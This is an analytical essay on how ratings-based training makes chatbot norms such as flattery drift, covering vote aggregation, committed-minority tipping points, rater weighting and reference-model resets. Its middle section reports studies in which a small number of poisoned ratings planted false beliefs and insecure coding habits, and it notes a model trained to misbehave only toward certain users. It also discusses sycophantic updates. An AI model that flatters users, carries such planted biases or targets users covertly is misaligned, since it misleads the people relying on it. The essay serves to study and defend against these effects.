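It can be right for a model to follow the few raters who care. For example, blind users may strongly prefer answers that describe a chart in words, while sighted users don't mind either way. A model that learns to include the description helps blind users and does little harm to the others. Indifference is more worrying when people don't care because they can't see what is at stake. Most users of a coding tool may rate secure and insecure code equally because both run, and a small group that likes the shorter, insecure version would then decide what everybody gets.

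### Why strong preferences count for so little

A majority with a slight preference can outvote a minority with a strong one, because a choice between two answers doesn't record how much the rater prefers one of them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their ratings makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but could badly hurt the students who need the money.

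Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on raters' pooled choices ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda score is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that raters compare every pair of answers equally often.

Under this rule, raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose an AI can give a flattering, frank or evasive answer about a business plan. 60% of raters like flattering answers best, 40% like frank ones best, and everyone likes evasive ones least. If the 40% pretend to prefer evasive answers to flattering ones, the scores change as follows.

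| Answer | Score with honest ratings | Score after 40% misreport |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 80% | 60% |
| Frank | 70% | 70% |
| Evasive | 0% | 20% |

Frank answers now score highest, although 60% of raters still prefer flattering ones. Raters who favor frankness won by voting against flattery, its main rival, at every opportunity. Their votes could be honest if they dislike flattery more than evasion.

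This tactic would probably work less well on a real chatbot. It relies on raters comparing flattering answers with evasive ones, which they can seldom do if the model rarely writes evasive answers. Ordinary users also have little reason to think about how a company will combine their ratings.

In a simple simulation, the learned scores closely matched the Borda count, as the theory predicted. Siththaranjan and colleagues then looked at HH-RLHF, where some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness ratings scored the harmful answer higher in 4% of cases, compared with 52% for one trained only on the helpfulness ratings. A model trained on both did so in 25% of cases, a compromise that neither group of raters had been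 instructed to aim for.

They also trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer. Judging answers by the bottom of that range cut the 25% to 13% with the better of two versions, while accuracy on ordinary questions fell only from 68% to 66%. This could protect low-income students in the admissions example, because an answer that leaves out the grant would score very badly with some raters. But it also gives small groups something close to a veto, so a few people who hate frank criticism could block it for everyone who wants it.

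### When a few never change their minds

Raters can also influence one another through the model. If people tend to reward whatever they are used to, each round's norm affects the next round's ratings. A committed minority, which always backs the same variant, can then cause the norm to switch suddenly.

Let z be the share of ratings that always back A. The other ratings follow the conformist rule f(p) = p + Dp(1 − p)(2p − 1), which favours whatever is already common. The norm in the next round is

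p′ = (1 − z)f(p) + z

The norm stops moving when p′ = p. That is true at p = 1, where every answer is A. Dividing the equation by 1 − p gives the condition for any other resting point:

Dp(1 − 2p) = z/(1 − z)

The left side measures how strongly the conformists pull the norm back towards B. It is largest at p = ¼, where it equals D/8. If z/(1 − z) is greater than D/8, the pull is too weak to stop A at any point, so A takes over completely. The tipping point is therefore

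z* = D/(8 + D)

This is 11% when D = 1 and 2.4% when D = 0.2.

A small change in z near the tipping point can have a large effect. With D = 1 and a model that starts out giving only B, a committed share of 10% raises A to 17% of answers, where it stays. With 12%, A eventually reaches 100%. A takes 26 rounds to pass half of all answers and only four more to pass 90%. A developer who saw the slow early rise could easily conclude that it was levelling off.

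Stronger conformity protects the existing norm because it pushes a rare variant's share down harder. Without any conformity, even a tiny share of committed raters eventually makes A the norm, although 1% would need 69 rounds to raise A from zero to half of all answers. Once A passes 50%, conformity raises its share instead of lowering it, so A remains the norm even if the committed raters leave. To restore B, its supporters would then need their own committed group above the same threshold.

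Committed opponents of A raise the tipping point only slightly. If 5% of ratings always back B, the tipping point for D = 1 rises from 11.1% to 12.2%. While A is rare, most conformists back B anyway, so making some of them permanent supporters of B changes little.

The conformists' opinion of A matters more. When D = 0.2, a slight content bias towards A (s = 0.1) lowers the tipping point from 2.4% to 0.6%, while an equally strong bias against A raises it to 5.3%. A small group is therefore most likely to succeed when it promotes something that others would like if they saw it more often.

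These thresholds are shares of ratings, not of people. If committed users rate 20 times as often as everyone else, they can make up only 0.6% of users and still supply 11% of the ratings.

However, a tipping point exists only if the other raters reward what is common. If they judge each answer by fixed tastes, the committed raters only add extra votes, as with the indifferent majority. Zhang and colleagues found that raters seem to prefer typical text, but nobody has measured how strongly a chatbot's users reward answers that follow its existing norms. The formula can explain why a sudden switch might happen, but a company can't yet use it to predict how many committed raters would cause one.

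### Tipping points among people and language models

Estimates of the share of committed people needed to overturn a convention vary widely, partly because researchers make different assumptions about how people respond to one another.

| Study | Participants | Committed share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Simulated agents that can hold two opinions at once | about 10% |
| Wyse and Foxall | Simulated agents that follow the majority of what they remember | 11% with three memories, 31% with 25 |
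| Centola and colleagues | 194 people in ten groups | about 25% |
| Ashery and colleagues | Groups of 24 or 48 language-model agents | 2% to 67% |

*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) models a population of agents who can each hold opinion A, opinion B or both. When one agent voices an opinion to another, the listener adds it if they don't already hold it. If they do, both agents drop any other opinion they have. If everyone else starts with B, committed supporters of A win quickly once they exceed about 10% of the population, and the time this takes grows only with the logarithm of the population size. Below that threshold, they can still win through a lucky run of conversations, but the expected wait grows exponentially with population size, so among a chatbot's millions of users they would in effect never win.

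*Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (Wyse and Foxall, 2024) models agents that remember the last few opinions they heard and voice the most common one. Its equation has the same form as the one for p′ above. Agents that remember three opinions follow the majority, which is the conformist rule with D = 1, so the threshold is 11%. The threshold rises towards 50% as agents remember more opinions, because a minority rarely dominates a large sample. Pooling many ratings could likewise make a chatbot's norm harder to overturn. If each round instead squares the odds of the more common answer (γ = 2 in the earlier example), the threshold is 17%.

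Changing a norm among real people took a larger minority. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) put participants in online groups of 20 to 30 and repeatedly paired them at random. Both members of a pair suggested a name for a pictured face, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people who always used a different name.

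When the newcomers made up less than 25% of a group, on average only 6% of the other participants were using the new name by the end. When they made up 25% or more, a majority always adopted it. One pair of groups differed by a single committed person, and the new name caught on only in the group with the extra person. The participants' choices suggested that they were relying on about 12 past rounds, and for a memory of that length the researchers' model predicted a threshold of 24.3%. This makes the result easier to reconcile with the lower thresholds from models that assume short memories. Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal figure.

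Language models can be much easier or much harder to shift. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had agents play a similar game with letters of the alphabet instead of names. They tested three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each in groups of copies of the same model. Agents could see their last few rounds and scored points for matching their partner. The agents did not know they belonged to a larger group, but the groups still settled on shared conventions.

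Groups were more likely to settle on some letters even when individual agents showed no initial preference for them. In one case, a Llama 3.1 agent choosing between the letters M and Q picked M 51% of the time in its first round, which was indistinguishable from chance. By its third round, it picked M 56% of the time because it responded differently to equivalent histories of the two letters. Most groups then settled on M.

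This hidden preference largely determined how many committed agents it took to change a convention. In one Llama 3 group, 2% were enough to replace the weaker letter, or one agent in a group of 48. Replacing the stronger letter in a Llama 2 group took a majority of 67%. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. One would expect this pattern from a conformist rule with an added content bias, although the agents in the experiment did not follow such a simple formula.

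Other work also suggests that no single threshold applies everywhere. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites research that typically finds tipping points of 20–30%, while *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) gives a range of 10–40% for models in which people differ in how committed they are. *Control of Complex Social Systems via Committed Minorities and Opinion Broadcast* (2026) presents a model in which the required share ranges from a small minority to almost half, depending on the settings. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021) reports that a very small share can be enough if people seldom change their views.

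All these studies involve people or agents who talk to each other, and in the two experiments they also benefited from agreeing. A chatbot's users usually gain nothing by wanting the same answers as strangers. The experiments are good evidence that committed minorities can cause sudden changes, but their thresholds should not be applied directly to ratings.

### What a few biased ratings can change

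*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence from training experiments. It tested whether a small number of biased ratings could change what a model with 7 billion parameters treats as true. After training on 100 biased ratings and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose a false statement about financial news in 73% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 34% without the biased ratings. Its score on a general knowledge test changed little, so a developer relying on such tests would probably have missed the problem.

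The result depended mainly on the number of biased ratings and much less on their share of the total. Most of the ordinary ratings concerned other subjects, so they did little to cancel the biased ones. The 100 biased ratings were about 1% of the whole dataset but probably almost all of the ratings on that question. The result is therefore consistent with the calculation for the indifferent majority, in which 1% of ratings have little effect unless β is very low. On a subject that few people ask about, a few determined raters may face no opposition, however many users the chatbot has.

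Biased ratings mostly failed to change the model's free-form answers. In one preliminary test, half of 10,000 ratings were biased, but the false claim appeared in only 16% of those answers. Code was an exception, with an insecure practice in 60% of the model's programs when 200 of 2,000 ratings were biased. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already does is easier than replacing its knowledge. If they are right, norms such as flattery may be more vulnerable than facts, because most models already flatter some of the time.

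The experiment used small open models, and its ordinary ratings came from a public dataset instead of a live product. Companies may filter suspicious ratings in ways that outsiders can't test. The free-form results are more reassuring than the multiple-choice ones and more relevant to everyday use.

The earlier paper *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models can be just as sensitive. Biased comparisons made up 1–5% of the data, and in 80–95% of cases, on average, the reward models preferred the content those comparisons promoted over answers that people had originally chosen. The chat models produced more of this content with each round of training, and in most experiments a single round doubled its frequency. This bias affected everyone's answers, whereas the model in the experiments by Williams and colleagues learned to treat 2% of users differently.

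### When some raters count for more

Developers may deliberately give some people more influence. Anthropic looked for crowdworkers who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model, expecting them to be better judges of its answers too. This resembles prestige bias, the human tendency to copy successful people without knowing which of their habits led to their success.

Giving some raters extra weight can improve a norm if they are better at recognising a good answer. Suppose lawyers correctly judge whether a contract is valid 80% of the time and other users do so 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the best way to combine their votes is to weight each by the logarithm of the rater's odds of being right. A lawyer's vote should count 3.4 times as much as another user's. Someone who is right only half the time should get no weight.

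*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind the method, points out that the standard approach assumes all annotators have the same preferences, although they differ in expertise, attention and values. Researchers can instead estimate how closely each person's choices follow the underlying reward and give more weight to those whose choices follow it more closely. This helps when annotators differ in skill or attention, but it is harder to justify when they differ in values, because an annotator who consistently wants something unusual can look much like one who isn't paying attention.

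A developer who measures reliability by agreement with other raters may strengthen the majority view. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A, and each rater's weight equals the current share of weighted votes that agree with them. A's share of the weighted vote rises to 69% after one update, 77% after two and 84% after three, even though nobody has changed their mind. B's supporters lose influence because they disagree with the majority, which makes them look even less reliable at the next update. Checking raters against questions with known answers would avoid this, but most questions of tone or values have no known answers.

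Heavy users know the product well and may notice problems that newcomers miss, but giving them more weight creates a similar loop. Users who dislike a chatbot's norms are likely to use it less or leave, so the extra weight would help preserve those norms regardless of what everyone else thinks.

Experts can also pass on tastes that have nothing to do with their expertise. Suppose 10% of the people rating a coding assistant are expert programmers, and the company gives their votes 3.4 times the normal weight because they are better at spotting bugs. They then have 27% of the total weight. If they all prefer terse explanations and the other raters split evenly, terse explanations win 64% of the weighted vote. With β = 0.1, ideal training would make more than 99% of explanations terse. Beginners would get more reliable code but might struggle to follow the explanations.

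The company could avoid this by weighting raters differently for different questions, so that experts have more influence when judging whether code works and a broader group decides how to explain it. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* recommends including a wider range of people and choosing their weights by democratic or jury-like principles. It also recommends attaching an anonymised rater ID to each piece of feedback. Without one, a company can't tell whether a thousand votes for terse explanations came from a thousand people or from ten.

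## Measuring drift and limiting it

A company that sees a norm change from one version of its chatbot to the next may not know the cause, and a fix that works for one cause can fail for another.

### One curve, two causes

Suppose flattery rises from 70% of answers to 81% over six update rounds. Users might like flattery for its own sake, a content bias of s = 0.1, or they might have no view on flattery but reward whatever is already common, with conformity of D = 0.2. Under the earlier recursions, the flattery rates predicted by these two explanations always differ by less than one percentage point. A developer who measured each version with 1,000 answers would have a margin of error of almost three points, too large to tell the explanations apart reliably. But the cause would affect whether retraining lasts. If the developer retrained the model to flatter in only 30% of answers, a content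 bias would bring flattery back to 44% within six rounds, whereas conformity would reduce it further, to 19%.

Researchers call this problem equifinality, which means that different mechanisms or starting points lead to the same final state. According to *Equifinality in empirical studies of cultural transmission*, it can arise in controlled experiments, field observations and simulations.

A common test for conformity plots the chance that a learner adopts a variant against the variant's current share. Conformists produce an S-shaped curve because they adopt rare variants less often than unbiased learners do, and common ones more often. Some simulations seemed to show that a preference for one variant produces the same curve. Smaldino, Aplin and Farine reran those simulations (*Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission*, 2018) and traced the resemblance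 to the analysis. Every run had started at 50%, and the analysis had pooled runs in which learners preferred A with runs in which they preferred B. Nearly all the data on low shares of A therefore came from learners who preferred B, and nearly all the data on high shares came from learners who preferred A. When Smaldino and colleagues varied the starting share from 0 to 100%, learners with a preference no longer produced an S-shaped curve.

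A developer could make the same mistake by pooling data from different topics. If users like flattery about their poems and frankness about their code, a plot of the combined data could appear to show conformity where there is none.

Data collected over time reveal more about how people learn from each other than a snapshot does. Kandler, Wilder and Fortunato (2017), in *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution*, simulated populations of up to 100 people under different rules about whom people learn from. Different rules often produced similar mixtures of cultural variants at any one moment, but larger differences in how long the most common variant remained the most common. Conformity lengthened that time, although chance often hid the effect in small populations. Kandler and colleagues recommend using such data to rule out processes that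 probably didn't operate, because several will usually remain possible.

*Bridging theory and data* tested two kinds of analysis on simulated data with known causes. The first used 30 years of records on individuals and their contacts, and it recovered the strength of conformity. The second, a snapshot analysis, used only a single figure for how much groups differed in one year, and it could detect conformity but not measure its strength. When the data came from unbiased copying, the snapshot analysis correctly ruled out conformity but gave two-thirds of the probability to a preference for rare variants. Before collecting any data, a company could run the same check by simulating drift from a known cause and seeing whether its planned analysis finds that cause.

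### What a developer would have to log

The quantities in the earlier equations require records that a company might otherwise discard.

| Record | What it allows a developer to calculate |
|---|---|
| Every candidate answer, including rejected ones | Spread, agreement and the selection differential |
| An anonymised ID for each rater, with the answers that person saw | How concentrated the ratings are, and whether people's tastes change |
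| Ratings by group, with the number of people in each group who rated nothing | Whether groups want different things, and who is missing |
| Each version's answers to the same fixed prompts | The norm p, and how much of the selection differential training passed on |

The last record needs many answers because the changes between rounds are small. With s = 0.1, a norm moves by at most about 2.4 points per round, and detecting that takes roughly 3,500 answers from each version. Comparing the newest version with one from five rounds earlier takes only about 150, because the difference has grown by then. A company should therefore keep old versions, or at least their answers.

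The fixed prompts should also include versions with different user histories attached. Otherwise the test would miss a model like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which behaved badly only towards users with a certain note in its memory.

Group records are a privacy risk because they could reveal raters' politics or health. A company can avoid asking about these traits by grouping raters according to how they rate, but this method finds only divisions that show up in the ratings.

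### Experiments that separate the biases

In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people went along with a group's obviously wrong answer. Kempe and Mesoudi (2014), in *Experimental and theoretical models of human cultural evolution*, explain that this isn't evidence of conformist bias in the technical sense, because the results don't show whether people adopted the majority view more often than the share of people holding it would imply. Similarly, finding that users approve of a chatbot's usual style wouldn't show conformist bias. To test for that bias, an experiment has to vary how common the style is.

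For example, a company could randomly assign users to a version that gives answer A either 20% or 80% of the time. After a few weeks, both groups would choose between the same pairs of answers. In the recursion that combines the two biases, A beats B by a margin of s + D(2p − 1). Suppose A wins by 4 points among users who rarely saw it and by 16 points among those who often did. The average of the two margins gives s = 0.10, and their difference divided by 1.2 gives D = 0.10. These would still be averages over people who may behave quite differently. Kempe and Mesoudi describe experiments in which some participants conformed while others ignored what was common.

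Other causes require retraining the model, perhaps on a small scale.

| Possible cause | What to vary | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Content bias | How often users have seen A | A wins by the same margin at every level |
| Conformity among users | How often users have seen A | A's margin grows with exposure |
| Exaggeration in training | Which answer an artificial 60% majority favours | The model gives the favoured answer much more than 60% of the time |
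| A few active raters | Whether each rating or each rater counts equally | The norm differs between the two |
| The model's own leaning | The starting norm, with no ratings | All runs end near the same norm |
| Chance | Only the random seed | Runs end at different norms |

It is easy to skip testing whether drift arose by chance. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave small models a trait and then repeatedly trained new copies on the previous copy's answers. In one case, a model's superstitious optimism grew strongly, but when the researchers repeated the later rounds ten times with new random seeds, the growth never recurred. In a similar case involving sycophancy, the growth recurred in five of ten repeats. Someone who saw only the first run in either case could have mistaken chance for a steady bias.

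A comparison between ordinary releases can't replace these experiments. As in the WildChat analysis, too many things change at once.

### Keeping or resetting the reference model

When training penalises a model for departing from a reference version, companies can limit drift by keeping that reference fixed. Suppose 20% of answers are flattering, and feedback gives flattery an advantage of Δr/β = 0.2, where Δr is the extra reward for flattery and β is the strength of the penalty. One round of ideal training then multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.22. If the same feedback arrives for ten rounds and the reference stays fixed, every round has the same optimum and flattery stays at 23%, but if each new version becomes the next reference, the increases multiply and flattery reaches 65%.

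A company can also set the reference to a weighted blend of the original model and the latest one, as in the theory Chen, He and colleagues (2026) develop in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*. The table applies their blending rule to the flattery example.

| Weight on the latest version | Flattery after ten rounds | Where flattery settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed reference) | 23% | 23% |
| 50% | 27% | 27% |
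| 90% | 48% | 65% |
| 100% (reset every round) | 65% | 100% |

Even a small permanent weight on the original model keeps flattery from reaching 100%. But if the feedback were five times as strong, flattery would still settle above 99% with a 10% weight on the original.

Chen and colleagues also found that a norm may never settle. When raters care about different things, three answers can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. If the reference resets every round, the model then keeps moving from one favourite to another. The researchers saw this when they simulated training with preferences derived from real human scores, and the swings were stronger when the latest version had a higher weight. Only 118 of about 5,000 cases contained a circle, and some of those may have arisen because the researchers picked a random quality, such as helpfulness, for each comparison. Still,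 when a norm swings back and forth, the cause may not be chance.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains one reason to move the reference: as a model improves, the penalty for leaving a fixed reference grows until it blocks further progress. But *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that a model distorted by noisy preferences passes its errors on once it becomes the next reference. Meta's character chatbots used a reference averaged over earlier checkpoints, which is a compromise between keeping the reference fixed and replacing it with the latest model.

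Companies also choose which model to start training from. *DRIFT* (2025), a method for learning from users' dissatisfaction, starts each round from the previous checkpoint. A model that starts out more flattering will probably end up more flattering, because real training stops before it reaches the ideal result, which wouldn't depend on the starting point.

Roe and colleagues provide the best experimental evidence on resets. They simulated users who always prefer the latest model's answers to the original's, and trained small models on these preferences over several rounds. When each round continued from the previous version, which also served as the reference, traits such as superstitious optimism usually persisted or grew. In some runs they reached an extreme. When each round restarted from the original model, traits mostly stopped growing, even though the preferred answers still came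 from the previous version. In the one exception, growth stopped after the second round.

The experiment moved the starting model and the reference together, so it doesn't show which of them mattered. Real users also don't always prefer the newest answers. But the traits grew in many settings, and the models remained fairly coherent, although their sentences became much shorter. A developer looking only for broken or nonsensical output would probably have missed the change. When new copies simply imitated old answers, without preferences, traits mostly persisted or faded. In one version of that test, which used documents instead of chats, they grew in only 12 of 270 trials.

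A practical compromise is to reset the reference rarely. In the flattery example, resetting once in ten rounds would leave flattery at 27%, because the norm moves only once per reference, however many rounds of the same feedback occur between resets. The company could run its fixed prompts before each reset and correct any norm it doesn't want to carry forward.

Reward models also carry old preferences forward. In the training loop that Wolf and colleagues describe, a company can use the newest reward model alone, average the scores of all the reward models so far, or merge their weights. Averaging would slow drift caused by a sudden change in raters, but it would also delay the correction of old mistakes.

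### A written standard as an anchor

Many developers write down how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Such a document can change p if developers use it to write training examples, instruct raters or score answers.

Suppose a standard asks for an even split between two views on a contested question, and it has a weight a in each round. Users' conformity has the rest of the weight. Using c(p) for the conformist recursion, the norm becomes

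p′ = (1 − a)c(p) + a/2

Near an even split, conformity multiplies any imbalance by 1 + D/2, and the standard multiplies it by 1 − a. The imbalance shrinks if the product is below 1, which requires

a > D/(2 + D)

For D = 0.2, the two majority outcomes disappear when the weight exceeds 9%, and the model returns to an even split from any starting point. A weaker standard still helps. With a = 5%, the majority view settles at 84% of answers instead of 100%.

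A standard that always favors the same answer has the same effect as a committed minority, so the same tipping points apply. With D = 0.2, a standard that favors frankness can remove a flattering majority if its weight exceeds 2.4%, or 5.3% if users prefer flattery with s = 0.1. Without conformity, the threshold for the same preference would be 9.1%, because frank answers would gain no advantage from becoming common. In that case, with a weight of 5%, flattery would settle at just under half of all answers.

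These weights refer to influence on a particular norm, so a thousand training examples about refusing dangerous requests add nothing to a standard's weight on flattery. The standard also has to stay the same in practice. If the latest version of the model judges whether answers comply, and that version has drifted towards flattery, it may start to count flattering replies as frank.

OpenAI's Model Spec didn't prevent the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The company concluded afterwards that stating its goals was not enough without strong evaluations to support them. It promised to treat problems with a model's personality or honesty as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good.

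As another kind of anchor, Roe and colleagues suggest alternating preference training with training on a fixed, curated set of examples. They have not tested this.

### Changing whose ratings count

Giving each user equal weight can remove the advantage of a few very active raters. Suppose 1% of users always back variant A and rate ten times as often as everyone else. They supply about 9% of the ratings, well above the tipping point of 2.4% for D = 0.2, so A eventually takes over. If the company counts each user once, their share falls to 1%, and A settles at about 6% of answers.

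This works only if the company acts before A passes 44% of answers. After that, conformity raises A's share to 100% even with the new weights, and the company would have to bring it back below 44% by other means, such as new training examples.

Weighting can also restore the balance between groups of users, but the result is less precise. Suppose 900 ratings come from one group and 100 from another, and the company gives both groups equal influence. The 1,000 ratings then contain only as much information as 360 equally weighted ones, so the random changes in the norm have almost three times the variance. Weighting also cannot recover the views of people who never rate. To include them, the company would have to ask a random sample of users directly.

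Community Alignment found roughly as much agreement as disagreement, which is the best recent evidence that changing the raters changes the norm. This evidence is indirect because Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not retrain a model on the same answers with different raters.

A stricter rule rewards an answer only if groups that usually disagree both like it. Community Notes, the system that adds context to misleading posts on the social network X, works on this principle. It models each rating of a note as

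rating ≈ average + rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

and estimates all these quantities from the ratings. Approval that comes from a shared viewpoint goes into the last term. A note appears publicly only if its quality, the part of its approval that viewpoint can't explain, is high enough.

Such a rule would stop a chatbot from drifting in a direction that only one side wants. Suppose 70% of raters favour A with s = 0.1 and 30% oppose it just as strongly. Pooling their ratings gives A a net advantage of 0.04, which would raise it from 20% to 80% in about 71 rounds. If the company instead uses the lower of the two groups' preferences and rewards A only when both are positive, A stays at 20%.

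The rule is much weaker against traits that everyone likes. If one group favours flattery with s = 0.1 and the other with s = 0.02, flattery still rises from 20% to 80%, but takes about 140 rounds instead of 38. Agreement rules might prevent a chatbot from endorsing each user's politics, because opponents would reject the same answer, but people on all sides could like praise for their business plans.

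The rule would also be hard to apply to chatbots, because usually only one person sees an answer, whereas many people can rate the same note on X. A company would have to show answers to raters with different views, either with the user's permission or by using invented conversations. These raters would lack the context that makes a user a good judge of whether an answer helped. Community Notes selects short notes on public posts, so its record is weak evidence about how the rule would work as a training signal for private conversations.

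### Putting varied answers back

Selection can't favour an answer the model no longer writes, so developers sometimes add answers from an earlier model or from people. In terms of the Price equation, this gives the judge more variation to select from.

The researcher who tested selection on Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B added answers from the original model to one run where the trait had become stuck because the candidates were nearly all alike. This restored the variety, and the judge's preferences began to move the trait again. In another run, the trait had climbed almost to the top of the scale. The researcher replaced the judge with one that always chose the least risky answer, and the trait fell. Both results are encouraging, but each comes from a single run and could partly reflect luck.

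Adding variety does not cure drift by itself, as a calculation with the researcher's rule illustrates. Suppose only 1% of candidates are frank, and the developer replaces a fifth of them with older answers, half of which are frank. Frank answers then make up 11% of the pool. If the judge slightly favors them (an agreement of 0.3), they make up about 20% of the answers kept, compared with 4% without the added answers. If the judge disfavors them equally, they make up less than 2%. Added variety therefore helps a judge that favors frank answers correct a norm faster, but a judge that disfavors them removes most of the added variety.

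Chen and colleagues prove a long-run version of this. If raters rank answers consistently and the reference resets every round, the top-ranked answer takes over even when some of the answers they compare come from a fixed, diverse source. This is consistent with the earlier finding that fresh human text limits drift, because that text enters training as examples to imitate, whatever raters think of it. In Chen and colleagues' model, the outside answers enter only the comparisons, where they can lose every time. A company that wants to preserve a rare but valuable way of answering should therefore put examples of it directly into the training set.

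### Whether developers' choices make drift irrelevant

One might object that these effects are too small to matter. A developer can cut flattery from 70% of answers to 10% in a single release by changing the training data or the instructions, whereas a preference of s = 0.1 moves it by a couple of percentage points. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. With changes that large and frequent, slow drift might never have time to build up.

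That is a good argument about norms that developers deliberately set. But developers also have to decide which changes to keep, and they base those decisions partly on users' reactions. For example, OpenAI launched the sycophantic GPT-4o update because test users had responded well.

Choosing among versions is also a form of selection, so the same mathematics applies. Suppose a company builds ten candidate versions whose flattery rates have a standard deviation of five points, and flattery correlates with the user metrics at 0.3. Picking the version with the best metrics raises flattery by an average of 2.3 points per release, about as much as a round of training on ratings with s = 0.1. Flattery rises without anyone choosing to increase it, even though every step in the process is deliberate. Large deliberate changes can hide this drift for a while, but they don't cancel it unless someone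 measures flattery.

### When an anchor is too strong

These remedies could also block good changes. A chatbot anchored to the medical consensus of 1960 would have kept describing homosexuality as a mental illness, however many of its users objected. In the equations, a standard of weight a blocks any new variant unless users' preference for it exceeds a/(1 − a). With a = 10%, that threshold is 0.11, so a variant with a weaker preference would not spread even if every user shared that preference. A fixed reference has a similar effect: with Δr/β = 0.2, an answer that starts at 1% rises to 1.2% and stays there.

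Users' ratings aren't a reliable guide to moral progress either. An advantage of s = 0.1 has the same effect whether people prefer an answer because it is wiser or because it is more flattering, so weakening the anchors would allow both kinds of change. The reasons people can give for their preference distinguish the two, but a thumbs-up doesn't record those reasons.

A company could give a standard more weight on some norms than on others. Rules against deceiving users should get a heavy weight, because a change in ratings is rarely a good reason to relax them. On contested moral questions, a lighter weight and regular revisions would leave more room for people to change their minds. The company could revise the standard whenever it resets the reference model, publish how the norms on its fixed prompts have changed, and keep only the changes it can defend on grounds other than popularity.
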